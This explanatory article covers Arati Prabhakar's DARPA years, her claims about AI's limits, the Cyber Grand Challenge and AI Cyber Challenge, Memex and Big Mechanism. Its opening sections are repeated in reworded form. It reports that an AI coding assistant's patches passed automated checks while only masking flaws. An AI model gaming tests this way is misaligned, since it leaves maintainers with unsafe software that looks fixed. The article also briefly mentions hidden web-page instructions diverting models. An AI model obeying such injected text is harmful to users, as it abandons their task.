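# Arati Prabhakar at DARPA, 2012–2017: the agency's early bets on machine learning

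## Who is Arati Prabhakar, and what did she say AI could and could not do?

Arati Prabhakar (born 1959) is an American engineer who directed the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense, from 30 July 2012 to 20 January 2017. In those years machine learning, the practice of building software by fitting a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand, became the main method of artificial intelligence (AI). Prabhakar had to decide how much of DARPA's money to spend on it. In public she both praised the technology and warned about it, and she continued to work on the subject as President Biden's science adviser from October 2022 to January 2025.

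Prabhakar holds a doctorate in applied physics from the California Institute of Technology. According to her official Defense Department biography, *Arati Prabhakar*, she joined DARPA in 1986 as a program manager, one of the experts the agency hires for limited terms to propose and run research programs. She worked on semiconductors and manufacturing and became founding director of the Microelectronics Technology Office. In 1993 President Clinton made her head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal body of about 3,000 people. She left for Silicon Valley in 1997, where she was chief technology officer at Raychem and then president of Interval Research. From 2001 to 2011 she was a partner in a venture capital firm. She returned to DARPA as director in 2012, nineteen years after she had left.

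Three months into the job, Prabhakar told a naval research conference how she wanted people to judge it. She expected the true effects to appear over one to three decades, and liked to imagine looking back from 2025, 2030 or 2035 (Pellerin, 2012, *New Director Details Elements of DARPA's Future Success*). The technologies she highlighted that day included an anti-ship missile, electronic warfare, cyber operations and the engineering of biology, but not AI.

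### How DARPA chooses programs

DARPA has one office building and no laboratories. Companies, universities and government laboratories do the research under contract. In April 2016 Prabhakar's special assistant Dick Urban counted 201 staff, including 98 program managers, running about 250 programs through some 2,000 contracts and other agreements. *DARPA S&T Program* (Urban, 2016) gives the program managers' usual term as four years.

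## Who is Arati Prabhakar, and what did she say AI could and could not do?

Arati Prabhakar (born 1959) is an American engineer who directed the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense, from 30 July 2012 to 20 January 2017. In those years machine learning, which builds software by fitting a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand, became the main method of artificial intelligence (AI). Prabhakar had to decide how much of DARPA's money to spend on it. In public she both praised the technology and warned about it. She continued to work on AI at the White House, where she was President Biden's science adviser from October 2022 to January 2025.

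Prabhakar holds a doctorate in applied physics from the California Institute of Technology. According to her official biography, the U.S. Department of War's *Arati Prabhakar* (the Defense Department has also used that name since 2025), she joined DARPA in 1986 as a program manager, an expert hired for a limited term to propose and run research programs. She worked on semiconductors and manufacturing and became founding director of the Microelectronics Technology Office. In 1993 President Clinton made her head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal body of about 3,000 people. In 1997 she left for Silicon Valley, where she was chief technology officer at Raychem and later president of Interval Research. From 2001 to 2011 she was a partner in a venture capital firm. She returned to DARPA as its director in 2012, after nineteen years away.

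*New Director Details Elements of DARPA's Future Success* (Pellerin, 2012) reports on a talk Prabhakar gave at a naval research conference three months into the job. She expected the true effects of her work to appear over one to three decades, and liked to imagine looking back on it from 2025, 2030 or 2035. The technologies she picked out that day included an anti-ship missile, electronic warfare, cyber operations and the engineering of biology, but not AI.

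### How DARPA chooses programs

DARPA has one office building and no laboratories of its own. Companies, universities and government laboratories do its research under contract. *DARPA S&T Program* (Urban, 2016), by Prabhakar's special assistant, lists 201 staff. Of these, 98 were program managers on four-year terms, who together ran about 250 programs and some 2,000 contracts and other agreements.

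Prabhakar described DARPA's division of labor in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Press Briefing with DARPA Director Arati Prabhakar from the Pentagon* (April 2013). Program managers listen to researchers and the military services and create programs from what they hear. Everyone else recruits those managers and builds a balanced portfolio from their ideas. She said the core of her own job was to let them take the risks needed for a high payoff. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reported from another of her talks that she was there to "manage risk through diversity".

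A DARPA program manager assembles a proposed set of projects with hard technical goals, a deadline and a budget, then must persuade the head of one of the agency's technical offices and, ultimately, the director. *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs* (Cheney and Van Atta, 2019) reproduces the questions the manager should be able to answer, which George Heilmeier drew up when he was director in the 1970s. What are you trying to do, without jargon? How do people do it today? What is new in your approach? Who cares? The remaining questions cover risk, cost, time and the "exams" that will show whether the work has succeeded.

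DARPA programs don't always follow this textbook version. Cheney and Van Atta studied nine and found no single process. In one, an AI program called Personalized Assistant that Learns, the initiative came from Tony Tether, the director at the time. He wanted machines that could reason and learn from experience, and he hired an office director to get them. When the research team proposed integrating every branch of AI, he rejected the proposal and demanded that the team refocus on learning. The program manager arrived only after the proposals were in. The work led to Siri, the assistant on Apple's phones. Cheney and Van Atta describe Tether's years as unusually top-down, and most of their cases date from the late 1980s and early 2000s, so the cases are poor evidence of how Prabhakar ran the agency.

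Her own statements mostly suggest that DARPA's work began with its program managers. In Worth's *Brainworks I*, an interview from about three years into her directorship, she called DARPA "a very bottoms-up organization" and credited its brain research to program managers who had watched wounded soldiers come home. But she also started some work herself. At the 2013 briefing, she said a study of future air combat came out of conversations she had with Frank Kendall, a senior Pentagon official, shortly after she arrived.

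If DARPA began a program while Prabhakar was director, she had the final say in approving it and could have directed the money elsewhere. That is weak evidence that the idea was hers, and no evidence that she chose the method or the research teams. Establishing any of that requires something more specific, such as a speech in which she argued for the program or a colleague's account of who proposed it. Some of the work she presented to Congress also began before she arrived, and some of what she approved produced its results after she left.

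The director can also stop work. Prabhakar told a panel in December 2016 that DARPA was "ruthless" about walking away from everything except its mission and culture (U.S. Department of Defense, 2016). This habit keeps the agency fresh, but Cheney and Van Atta note that DARPA's support for AI has come in bursts of about five years, and that a halt can badly disrupt the researchers who depend on it.

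DARPA's budget was shrinking when Prabhakar took over. In her Senate testimony of 12 April 2016, *Strategy and Implementation of the Department of Defense's Technology Offsets Initiative* (Prabhakar, 2016), she asked for $2.973 billion for fiscal year 2017, $105 million more than Congress had appropriated for 2016. The budget had fallen by 20 percent in real terms from 2009 to 2013, including an 8 percent cut across the whole agency in 2013. Urban's figures show a similar fall, from $3.353 billion to $2.699 billion in constant 2016 dollars, and the 2017 request would still have left DARPA 13 percent below its 2009 level. An annual budget of about $3 billion over 250 programs averages $12 million a program. AI had to compete for money with spaceplanes, disease diagnostics and atomic clocks, and Urban lists "next-generation AI" as one of seventeen focus areas.

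### Three waves of AI

Prabhakar's fullest account of AI is a set of slides, *Powerful But Limited*, which sorts the field into three waves and grades each on four abilities: perceiving, learning, abstracting and reasoning. The slides are undated, but they call her director and mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that internet trolls taught to be offensive within a day of its release in March 2016. She must therefore have finished them between late March 2016 and January 2017.

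Prabhakar adopted the three-wave framework from one of her office heads, much as she adopted programs from her managers. John Launchbury, who headed DARPA's Information Innovation Office, had begun speaking of three waves in 2015. In Galois' *John Launchbury*, a page from the software company he founded, he recalls wanting to make sense of the burst of machine learning and put his office's research in context. DARPA's notice for its video on the subject, reprinted in The Living Library's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, also lists him as the presenter.

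Handcrafted knowledge came first. Engineers write rules for a well-defined domain and the software reasons over them, as in planning tools and expert systems. Prabhakar stressed that this approach was still solving hard problems. But it cannot learn, and it handles uncertainty poorly. She illustrated this with DARPA's race for driverless vehicles over 140 miles of dirt track in California and Nevada. No vehicle finished in 2004. They followed their satellite waypoints very accurately, but they failed to detect real obstacles or swerved to avoid nonexistent ones. Five vehicles finished in 2005, which Prabhakar attributed to a probabilistic algorithm that learned the terrain from large amounts of sensor data.

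That algorithm belongs to the second wave, statistical learning, in which engineers build a statistical model for a particular kind of problem and train it on a lot of data. Prabhakar credited its rise to better algorithms, power-efficient processors, large markets and the volume of data, which by her figures had grown from 130 exabytes in 2005 to 7,910 in 2015 (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Such systems can classify and predict with great subtlety. Her slides list image recognition, Siri and the Go-playing program AlphaGo as examples. But she said these systems had no grasp of context and "minimal reasoning ability".

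The third wave, contextual adaptation, did not exist yet. In it, engineers would create systems that build models to explain real-world phenomena, learn and reason as they encounter new tasks, and communicate naturally with people. Her slides list no weaknesses for it. It served as a research agenda, and one item, explainable AI, became a program of that name. DARPA announced the program in August 2016, while she was still director, and the research began in 2017, after she had left.

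### The baby with the toothbrush

On 2 May 2016, Prabhakar told a general audience at the Atlantic Council's Global Strategy Forum that AI was very powerful and very valuable to the military, but "still quite fundamentally limited". She illustrated this with two pictures, according to the defense news site Breaking Defense. In one, a machine had correctly identified a construction worker in an orange vest beside a road. The other showed a fat-cheeked baby clutching a toothbrush, and the machine had captioned it "a young boy is holding a baseball bat".

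Defense One's *Pentagon research chief* (2016) paraphrases Prabhakar as saying that image systems were by then statistically better than people at identifying pictures. But when they failed, she said, they were "wrong in ways that no human would ever be wrong". She called this a critically important caution about where and how to use "this generation" of AI.

Her comparison conflates two tasks. Machines had overtaken people at sorting photographs into a fixed list of categories. The toothbrush caption came from a system by Andrej Karpathy and Li Fei-Fei, then both at Stanford, that does the harder task of writing a whole sentence about a picture. As reported in the press, she also didn't say how often such mistakes happen, so the example only illustrates her argument.

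The argument can be sound without a measurement, though, because it concerns what an average leaves out. In an invented example, a person checks 100 images and makes 5 errors, each of which does 1 unit of harm. A machine checks the same images and makes 3 errors. Two do 1 unit of harm each, and the third does 20. The machine is more accurate, at 97 percent against 95, but its errors do 22 units of harm and the person's do 5. If the other numbers stay the same, the machine is the worse choice whenever its third error does more than 3 units of harm.

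Suppose a person reviews the machine's answers. Most people can easily spot a mistake that no human would make. If the reviewer catches only the 20-unit error, the total drops to 2 units, which is better than either the person or the machine could do alone. Strange errors are therefore at least as much a reason to pair people with machines as a reason not to use machines, though the pairing fails when nobody has time to check the answers.

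The toothbrush example makes it easy to confuse how strange an error is with how much harm it does. Breaking Defense described a hypothetical armed robot that mistakes a civilian's broom for a rifle and opens fire, but acknowledged that experienced soldiers have made similar mistakes. Ordinary human errors can be catastrophic too. Strange errors pose an added problem because commanders cannot foresee them, whereas they know roughly when a tired sentry will make mistakes and can plan for that.

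After the talk, Prabhakar told GCN, a trade publication on government technology, that AI was useful to a pilot who meets an unknown radar signal and needs a jamming profile immediately. But she said a self-driving car that relies on sophisticated image understanding might be "imperfect in some dangerous ways". Both situations require quick decisions, but they differ in what is available without AI. The military could take months or years to field a countermeasure to a new signal, so even an unreliable jammer may be better than none, whereas a car already has a competent driver. Breaking Defense added that people have had some 530 million years of evolution to get good at seeing but have no natural sense for radio waves.

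She was also cautious about data. She told Worth that everyone in national security was trying to harness it, but that it was often noisy, and the job was to find the value without getting confused. The chatbot Tay, for example, had plenty of fresh data, which made it worse. At the Atlantic Council she asked for machines that help people understand causes, "not just correlations". More data of the same kind does not by itself reveal causes, since two things can occur together in a million records without either causing the other.

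Prabhakar therefore expected people to remain part of the decision. Defense One quoted her as "having trouble imagining a future where a machine will sort of tell us" the right thing to do. She had told Worth that people often confuse two questions: what a technology can do, and what human beings choose to let it do. She said nobody was less keen to give up control than the soldier in the field. But control requires some understanding of what the machine is doing, and she admitted that machine learning had made this harder.

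### How her claims have aged

Prabhakar limited her criticisms to what machines could not do "today", and she was paying researchers to solve those problems. How quickly did that happen, and did it happen in the way she expected?

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A New Wave of Artificial Intelligence* has Prabhakar suggesting that films and familiar products had created a false perception that AI was exploding. This is a reporter's paraphrase, and it may be harsher than what she said, since three weeks earlier she had told the Senate that a "new and powerful wave" of AI was sweeping commercial and military applications. Her Senate statement proved a much better guide to the following decade than the remark in the magazine.

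Her claim about transfer also no longer holds. She said that taking what AI systems learn in one domain and using it in another was "something that they can't really do at all today". That was a little too strong even in 2016. The captioning system on her own slide started from a network that had already learned to classify photographs, and used that learning to write sentences about them. That transfer was between two similar visual tasks, whereas the general-purpose language models of 2025 and 2026 transfer what they learn across much more varied tasks. A single model can translate, write software, explain a contract and describe a photograph, and it can often pick up an unfamiliar task from a few examples in the request.

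The breadth of these models' training data, which includes something from nearly every domain, surely explains much of what looks like transfer, but it does not explain their success on new problems. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose organizers set new problems every year.

This is also a problem for the three-wave scheme, which ties each set of abilities to a way of building systems. Under the scheme, statistical learning would give prediction with little reasoning, and reasoning about new tasks would come only with explanatory models. Developers instead got much of that reasoning by making statistical models vastly larger and training them further. According to Galois, Launchbury returned to his scheme eight years after introducing it, to work out where ChatGPT and similar models fit.

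The claim about inhuman errors has lasted better, if we drop the word "ever". A current model would very probably recognize the toothbrush, but models of 2025 and 2026 still fail in ways that a competent person would not. They can cite a nonexistent court case with a convincing reference, and instructions hidden in a web page can divert them from the user's task. They also make errors that people make. A model that learns from human writing picks up popular misconceptions, and a reviewer who shares a misconception will miss the error. These errors may now be the more troublesome kind, because human review depends on the mistake looking odd.

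By 2025, driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities. Waymo, the largest American operator, got there by combining image recognition with radar, laser sensors and detailed maps, so that its cars can still respond correctly when the cameras make a mistake.

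## How did the Cyber Grand Challenge work, and what did it show?

The Cyber Grand Challenge was a DARPA contest in which computers looked for security flaws in unfamiliar software, repaired their own copies of it and attacked their rivals' copies, all without human help. DARPA announced it in October 2013, about fifteen months after Prabhakar became director, and held the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. The competing machines used almost no machine learning.

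### Why DARPA held a contest

In 2013 experts still found and fixed most security flaws by hand. DARPA's *Announcement of Competition under the America COMPETES Act* (2013) describes a constant cycle of intrusion, discovery and patching (changing a program to remove a flaw), in which a skilled analyst could spend weeks or months on one problem. Program analysis tools, which automate the study of how software behaves, could help the analyst but not do the whole job. According to InformationWeek's *DARPA Cyber Defense Challenge*, program manager Mike Walker told reporters that the field was thought to be "on the verge of a breakthrough".

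Walker modeled the challenge on DARPA's races for driverless vehicles. In its press release, DARPA (2013) said it would fund the most compelling proposals and let anyone else enter at their own expense. The open track brought in people whom ordinary contracts would have missed. Shellphish, a group from the University of California, Santa Barbara, was too busy to apply when DARPA invited funded proposals. Team Shellphish (2017) recalls in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* that its members entered later without funding and built their first system in two and a half weeks. They qualified, won $750,000 to continue, and eventually came third.

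A contest among machines also gave DARPA something to measure. In *Machine vs. Machine* (2015), Walker predicted that the first systems would be unable to compete meaningfully with expert analysts or defend working networks, so he wanted to give them "a league of their own".

Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, put the challenge's budget at $55 million. That is almost $20 million a year over the nearly three years from announcement to final, compared with an average of about $12 million for a DARPA program. The final's three prizes of $2 million, $1 million and $750,000 made up only 7 percent of the budget.

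There seems to be no public account of whether Prabhakar shaped the plan for the contest or only approved it. Walker arrived in January 2013, during her first year. DARPA credits him with launching the contest, and its press release quotes him and his office director, Dan Kaufman, but not her. She was enthusiastic about the result at the award ceremony, but that doesn't show what part she had in the decision.

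### From a hundred teams to seven

More than 100 teams entered. In the qualifying round, on 3 June 2015, their cyber reasoning systems (programs that find and repair software flaws without human help) had 24 hours to examine 131 previously unseen pieces of software. For each piece, a system had to return a repaired version and, if it could, an input that crashed the original. The seven finalists ranged from a team of engineers at Raytheon, a large defense contractor, to a professor and a postdoctoral researcher from the University of Idaho.

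All the software ran on DECREE, a miniature operating system that DARPA built for the contest. DECREE offers programs only seven services, such as sending data or reserving memory, whereas Linux offers more than 300. This spared the teams much of the work of modeling a real computer. Many members of Shellphish thought DECREE did more than anything else to make the contest possible, which is also a reason to be careful about generalizing from the results.

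### What happened in a round

The finalists' machines stood on a hotel stage, disconnected from outside networks, while their designers watched from a lounge. The only data link was a robot that moved Blu-ray discs. The official archive, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, records 96 rounds in a little over nine hours, or just under six minutes each. The organizers released 82 network services, small programs that respond to requests from other computers.

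When a new service arrived, every system received an identical copy in machine code, without the human-readable source code. Each system searched for inputs that made the service misbehave. To prove that a flaw mattered, it had to either crash the service in a precisely controlled way, which stood in for taking over a computer, or extract secret data from the service's memory. The organizers ran each submitted attack against the rivals' copies in the following round.

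Meanwhile the system could submit a patched copy of its own service. The organizers took the service offline for one round before the patch went live, and let rivals download the patched copy and look for remaining flaws. They also sent ordinary requests to every copy to check whether it still worked and measure how much it had slowed down. One team had its system plant a decoy flaw in most of its patched copies. No attack could reach the flaw on the contest hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it.

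The systems searched for flaws mainly by fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of varied inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. It works well on large programs but gets stuck when a program checks for a specific value. If a service requires a particular four-byte value, for instance, there are about 4.3 billion possibilities to guess from. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and solves for the value that passes the check, but it becomes very slow on large programs. Shellphish combined the two, using symbolic execution whenever the fuzzer got stuck.

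Descriptions of two of the top three systems suggest that they used very little machine learning, though nobody seems to have audited all seven. Shellphish's list of its released software includes a fuzzer, a symbolic execution engine, equation solvers and patching tools, but nothing that it describes as a model trained on data. *DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, a student poster (Musca, 2016), gives a similar list for the winner, Mayhem. According to Shellphish, all seven finalists used the same public fuzzer, AFL. AFL builds on inputs that worked earlier in its search of a program, but it does not carry what it finds over to the next program. Consistent with this, Prabhakar's slides on the three waves of AI list cybersecurity under the first, handcrafted knowledge.

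### The scoring rule

For each service in each round, a system earned

**availability × security × evaluation × 100 points.**

*House Rules*, the organizers' paper (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), explains the terms. Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch broke the service's functions or slowed it by more than 5 percent. Security was 2 if every attack on the system's copy of the service failed and 1 if any succeeded. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals that the system successfully attacked. The organizers multiplied the terms so that no team could win by excelling at only one, for example by running a service that was perfectly secure because it did nothing.

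A perfect system therefore earned 1 × 2 × 2 × 100 = 400 points. An idle system, which left the original service running and attacked nobody, earned 1 × 2 × 1 × 100 = 200 points, or 100 if a rival broke in. If a system's patch lowered availability to 0.9, no rival broke into it, and it broke into three of its six rivals, it would earn 0.9 × 2 × 1.5 × 100 = 270 points.

Patching was risky because it took a service offline for a round. Leaving aside points for attacking, a system that patched a service that wasn't being successfully attacked gave up 200 points. It gained 100 for each later round in which the patch stopped an attack, so it needed two such rounds to break even. Competitors proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 services, so every patch to the other 62 lost points.

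The final scores show how much this mattered. The table sets them beside Team Shellphish's counts of successful attacks.

| System (team) | Points | Services where it broke into a rival | Services where a rival broke into it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mayhem (ForAllSecure) | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra (TECHx) | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish (Shellphish) | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus (Deep Red) | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
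| Galactica (CodeJitsu) | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima (CSDS) | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy (disekt) | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

Mechanical Phish broke into the most services and lost the fewest of its own, but it came third. Its designers had guessed that about 70 percent of the services would be exploitable, so they programmed it to patch everything. It lost around 17,000 points in the rounds when services were offline for patching. In its designers' own simulation, it would have come second with 267,065 points if it had never patched, and first with 271,506 if it had patched each service only after attacking it.

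Mayhem broke down around the middle of the match and made its last successful attack in round 49. In DARPA's published score files, its points per round from about round 40 onward are almost exactly what an idle system would have earned. It still won because it had already built up a large enough lead.

### The idle system that came third

In early 2017 an independent analyst used those files to calculate that a system that did nothing all day would have scored 258,500 points, enough for third place and $750,000. A perfect system would have scored 568,800, so Mayhem won with 47 percent of the possible points and 4.5 percent more than a system that did nothing. Shellphish's own estimate for doing nothing was 255,678, also enough for third. Shellphish assumed that once anyone had broken into a service, the attacks would continue in every later round, while the analyst counted only the rounds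 in which an attack succeeded.

The analyst cautioned that the calculation used the organizers' round-by-round scores without checking them, and that it may have missed attacks that failed against the rivals' patched copies but would have worked on an unpatched one. Missing such attacks would make the idle score too high. Shellphish doubted that teams had held back many attacks because of patches, since ForAllSecure patched only ten services, leaving an easy target on most of the rest.

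The analyst did not blame the contest's design for this result, but took it as a sign of how hard the problem was and how incomplete the systems were. Nobody scored consistently well without both proving flaws and patching them, which was what DARPA wanted. In *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, a security author also did not blame DARPA, and called the ranking a coincidence of the teams' scores. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) draws a harsher lesson, that reducing security to a single number can reward undesirable behavior.

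The harsher reading seems right about patching. In the qualifying round, the organizers tested every repaired copy with their own attacks, and an idle system scored zero. They dropped those attacks for the final because they expected the systems to keep changing their patches. Rivals made few successful attacks, so most patches had nothing to stop. Price and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the organizers' attacks might have encouraged more defense and better shown the systems' patching abilities. The final was a fairer test of finding flaws, and the low numbers for that task do reflect what the machines could do.

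### What the machines had proved

Three weeks before the final, Walker was unsure that the idea "makes conceptual sense", as he put it in DARPA's *Top Teams' Automated Cybersecurity Systems Preparing for Final Face-off* (2016). Afterward he announced "clear proof of principle". His claim was fair if the principle was that a machine could find, prove and repair a flaw without human help. One finalist found a version of a notorious flaw in the mail program Sendmail. Researchers had published papers on why automated tools could not find the original flaw.

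Prabhakar said in a statement from DARPA (2016) that the aim was to "break past the reactive patch cycle we're living in today". *DARPA*, a Department of Defense news report from Las Vegas, quotes her telling the audience that the agency's other ambitions were out of reach "unless we can trust our data, trust our networks". She hoped for a foundation of security, but "not invulnerability". Walker said the prototypes worked only on a very simple operating system, used enormous computing power on small examples, and needed a huge amount of engineering before they could guard a real network.

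The next day, Mayhem faced expert human teams at DEF CON, the hacker conference held alongside the final. The conference had invited Mayhem to its annual capture-the-flag tournament, in which teams attack and defend software, and the organizers had adopted DARPA's format so that a machine could take part. Mayhem finished last of 15, as Walker had predicted, though according to Musca it was at times ahead of some human teams.

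### What language models changed

DARPA returned to the problem in 2023, six years after Prabhakar left, with the AI Cyber Challenge. This time the systems worked on the source code of real open-source software, such as the network tool curl, and DARPA gave each finalist $50,000 in credits for large language models. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025, including Shellphish, which came fifth. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, DARPA also required finalists to publish their systems.

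The finalists together found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organizers had planted (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. DARPA also counts 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, with 11 patches. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest written partly by competitors and organizers, counts 25 such flaws and 12 patches.

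DARPA's figure of about $152 per task makes the work sound cheaper than it was, because DARPA counts any successful submission as a task, including a verdict on someone else's bug report, and several teams could succeed with the same flaw. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the program manager's slides (Carney), gives total spending of $359,000 on computing and language models. Divided among the 72 different flaws that DARPA counts, planted and real, that is about $5,000 each, which is still cheap compared with weeks of an expert's time but excludes the cost of building the systems.

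To see how much of the improvement came from language models, Zhang and colleagues tested an older method, running an ordinary fuzzer on the 63 planted flaws. It found 34. The finalists found 22 that it had missed, and Zhang and colleagues give language models most of the credit. One team that used only ordinary fuzzing and language models found several of the 22. This is good evidence for their conclusion, though the fuzzer had at most six hours per run and the teams had spent two years on their systems.

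The models helped because they could analyze code. Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in tasks that showed the system a recent code change, and a model could use it to write an input aimed at that change. Models could also work out the format of a PDF or spreadsheet file from the code that reads it, whereas random changes to a file mostly produce unusable files. The models made the most difference in software written in Java, where the fuzzer found only 4 of 23 flaws, compared with 30 of 40 in C.

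As in 2016, reliability decided the ranking. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, largely because the systems in second and third place stopped working partway through the 143-hour final. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have reached the top three.

Automated systems are still worse at repairing flaws than at finding them. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general-purpose programming assistant, the planted flaws along with inputs that triggered them. It produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but human reviewers rejected 20 of them. Some hid the symptom without fixing the cause, for example by cutting off an endless loop after a fixed number of steps. Others changed what the software did. Among the finalists, about 84 percent of Team Atlanta's patches were correct, compared with 23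 percent for the least accurate of the top four. A maintainer who installs such patches without reading them could end up with software that passes its tests but is still unsafe.

The assistant in that test ran on a model from February 2025, and models have become much better at programming since. Andrew Carney, the program manager, told Axios that the 2025 results were "the new floor". In 2016 DEF CON's organizers could let a machine compete without worrying that it might win, but by July 2026 better models had affected the human contests on which DARPA had modeled its own. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) advises organizers to set their rules on AI according to whether a contest is meant to teach or to rank people. It does not recommend a ban or predict that the old way of competing will survive unchanged.

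## What did DARPA's data and machine-learning programs produce?

The machines in the Cyber Grand Challenge relied mostly on hand-designed techniques. DARPA funded machine learning through other programs, some of which Prabhakar inherited when she arrived in July 2012. Deep Learning began in 2010, according to her slides, and DARPA had announced XDATA, a program to develop tools for large data sets, in March 2012. She also inherited work on jammers that learn to counter unfamiliar radio signals. In 2016, she testified that DARPA was working with the military services to move this technology into the F-18 and F-35 aircraft.

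Memex, Big Mechanism, the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge and Data-Driven Discovery of Models (D3M) began under Prabhakar. Her slides date Memex to 2013 and Big Mechanism to 2015, but research on both seems to have started in 2014. MIT Lincoln Laboratory worked on Memex from 2014 to 2017. SRI International's *PLEIADES* (2019), the final report on one Big Mechanism project, gives a contract start date of 3 July 2014.

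DARPA's Deep Learning program funded research on neural networks with many layers, the method behind most of today's AI. Prabhakar's slides list Facebook's AI laboratory under Yann LeCun and Baidu's under Andrew Ng as commercial results of DARPA's research. It is hard to judge how much credit DARPA deserves, because LeCun had worked on neural networks since the 1980s and both companies had their own reasons to hire AI researchers.

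XDATA's most lasting products were open-source tools. The program helped pay for Apache Spark, which spreads a large calculation over many computers, and for two tools for the programming language Python: Bokeh, which draws interactive charts, and Dask, which runs calculations in parallel. Spark became a standard tool for large data sets, but it would probably have existed without XDATA, because researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had begun it in 2009 and had other sponsors.

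DARPA also started several smaller efforts under Prabhakar. Probabilistic Programming for Advancing Machine Learning aimed to let programmers describe how their data might have arisen and leave the statistics to general-purpose software. MUSE looked for patterns in more than 20 terabytes of open-source programs to repair flaws and generate new code. Prabhakar told the Senate that MUSE had repaired Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in encryption software. Brandeis explored ways to share data while preserving privacy.

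### Memex and the search for traffickers

Memex built search tools for one subject at a time, beginning with human trafficking. Help Net Security's *DARPA's Memex project aids fight against human trafficking* quotes DARPA's complaint that ordinary search engines missed the deep web (pages they do not index), ignored content that pages shared, and returned only a list of links. Trafficking investigators need to see shared content because an advertisement for sex may look unremarkable until they find the same phone number in hundreds of others.

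FedScoop's *Memex* reports 17 contract teams, whose software also searched sites reachable only through the anonymity network Tor. One team indexed more than 150 million American sex advertisements over three years, according to USC Information Sciences Institute's *The Human Trafficking Project*. Scientific American's *Human Traffickers Caught on Hidden Internet* describes tools that could draw a phone number, email address or worker as a hub with lines to every connected website. Other displays mapped where people posted the most advertisements.

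ExecutiveGov quoted program manager Wade Shen as saying that more than 33 agencies had used Memex and that New York prosecutors had used it to find and prosecute traffickers. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which released ten of its own Memex tools as open-source software, later counted more than 30 agencies using Memex worldwide and named the Manhattan District Attorney's trafficking unit as one of the biggest users. These figures are good evidence that the tools reached users, but there seems to be no public study of how many victims the police would have missed without them.

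The program raises a privacy problem. The USC team says only that a "non-trivial" share of its advertisements indicate trafficking. Many of the others presumably came from adults selling sex by choice, who may have good reason to fear a police database. Even accurate software would flag many of them. If 10,000 of a million advertisements involved trafficking, and the software flagged 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest, it would flag 9,000 advertisements correctly and 49,500 wrongly, so about 85 percent of its flags would be wrong.

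DARPA replied that Memex covered only publicly available information and that it did not want research on unmasking anonymous services. That addresses the worry about hacking but not the one about aggregation, because three years of linked advertisements can reveal where a person has lived and worked even if each advertisement reveals little. A better reply is that an alarm is only a lead, which an investigator must check before acting. How well this protects people depends on the investigator, whom DARPA could not control once it had released the software.

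### Big Mechanism and the cancer papers

The early results on Prabhakar's slides include a web of causes and effects that software had built from 1,000 research papers. Big Mechanism, a program originated by program manager Paul Cohen, funded this kind of work. Pharmafile's *How 'deep reading' of the scientific literature will benefit pharma* (2015) describes the program as a $45 million effort planned for four and a half years.

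Cohen's teams worked on signaling in cancer cells. Proteins in a cell switch one another on and off in chains, often by attaching a phosphate group, and many cancer drugs interrupt these chains. If protein A activates B and B activates C, a drug that blocks A should reduce the activity of C. The links are scattered across more than a million papers. A Big Mechanism system had to read the papers, assemble the links into a model, and use the model to explain what a drug did.

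MITRE, a research nonprofit that DARPA hired to run the tests, first gave the teams 1,000 papers and one week (MITRE, 2018). For each interaction, a system had to name the two molecules, say what one did to the other, and quote the supporting text. Of the interactions that MITRE's biologists graded, 23 to 63 percent were correct, depending on the team. Scientists with little training in this work averaged 85 percent on a smaller set of papers. But the systems were much better than the scientists at assigning each protein its standard database number, which matters because different proteins can share a name. When they had named the right molecules, the systems got both numbers right 70 to 81 percent of the time, and the scientists only 31 percent.

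Combining people and machines was attractive but slow. When one team's scientists edited its system's findings, accuracy rose from 59 to 96 percent, but output fell from an estimated 62 correct findings a day to 8.

In the second test, MITRE asked for each paper's main findings instead of every interaction. A leading system found 66 percent of the simplest interactions, where one protein binds to another or attaches a phosphate group to it, and 81 percent of what it reported was correct. All the systems did poorly on indirect effects, such as A increasing B's effect on C.

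For the third test, MITRE chose 20 large changes in protein levels that researchers had measured in melanoma cells after drug treatment. The two best systems gave plausible explanations for 19 and 17 of them. To count as plausible, an explanation had to connect the drug to the measured protein through an unbroken chain, with evidence for each link, and fit what biologists knew about the cells.

The result is impressive, but it falls short of discovering twenty mechanisms, because the teams knew the outcomes they had to explain and nobody tested the explanations in a laboratory. Some explanations contained no intermediate steps, because the protein researchers had measured was the drug's own target. Machine reading supplied only 40 percent of the links in one system's explanations and 62 percent in the other's. People or human-edited databases supplied the rest, and every team used human expertise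 somewhere. This suited DARPA, which had never required full automation, but it means the scores measure the combined performance of people and software.

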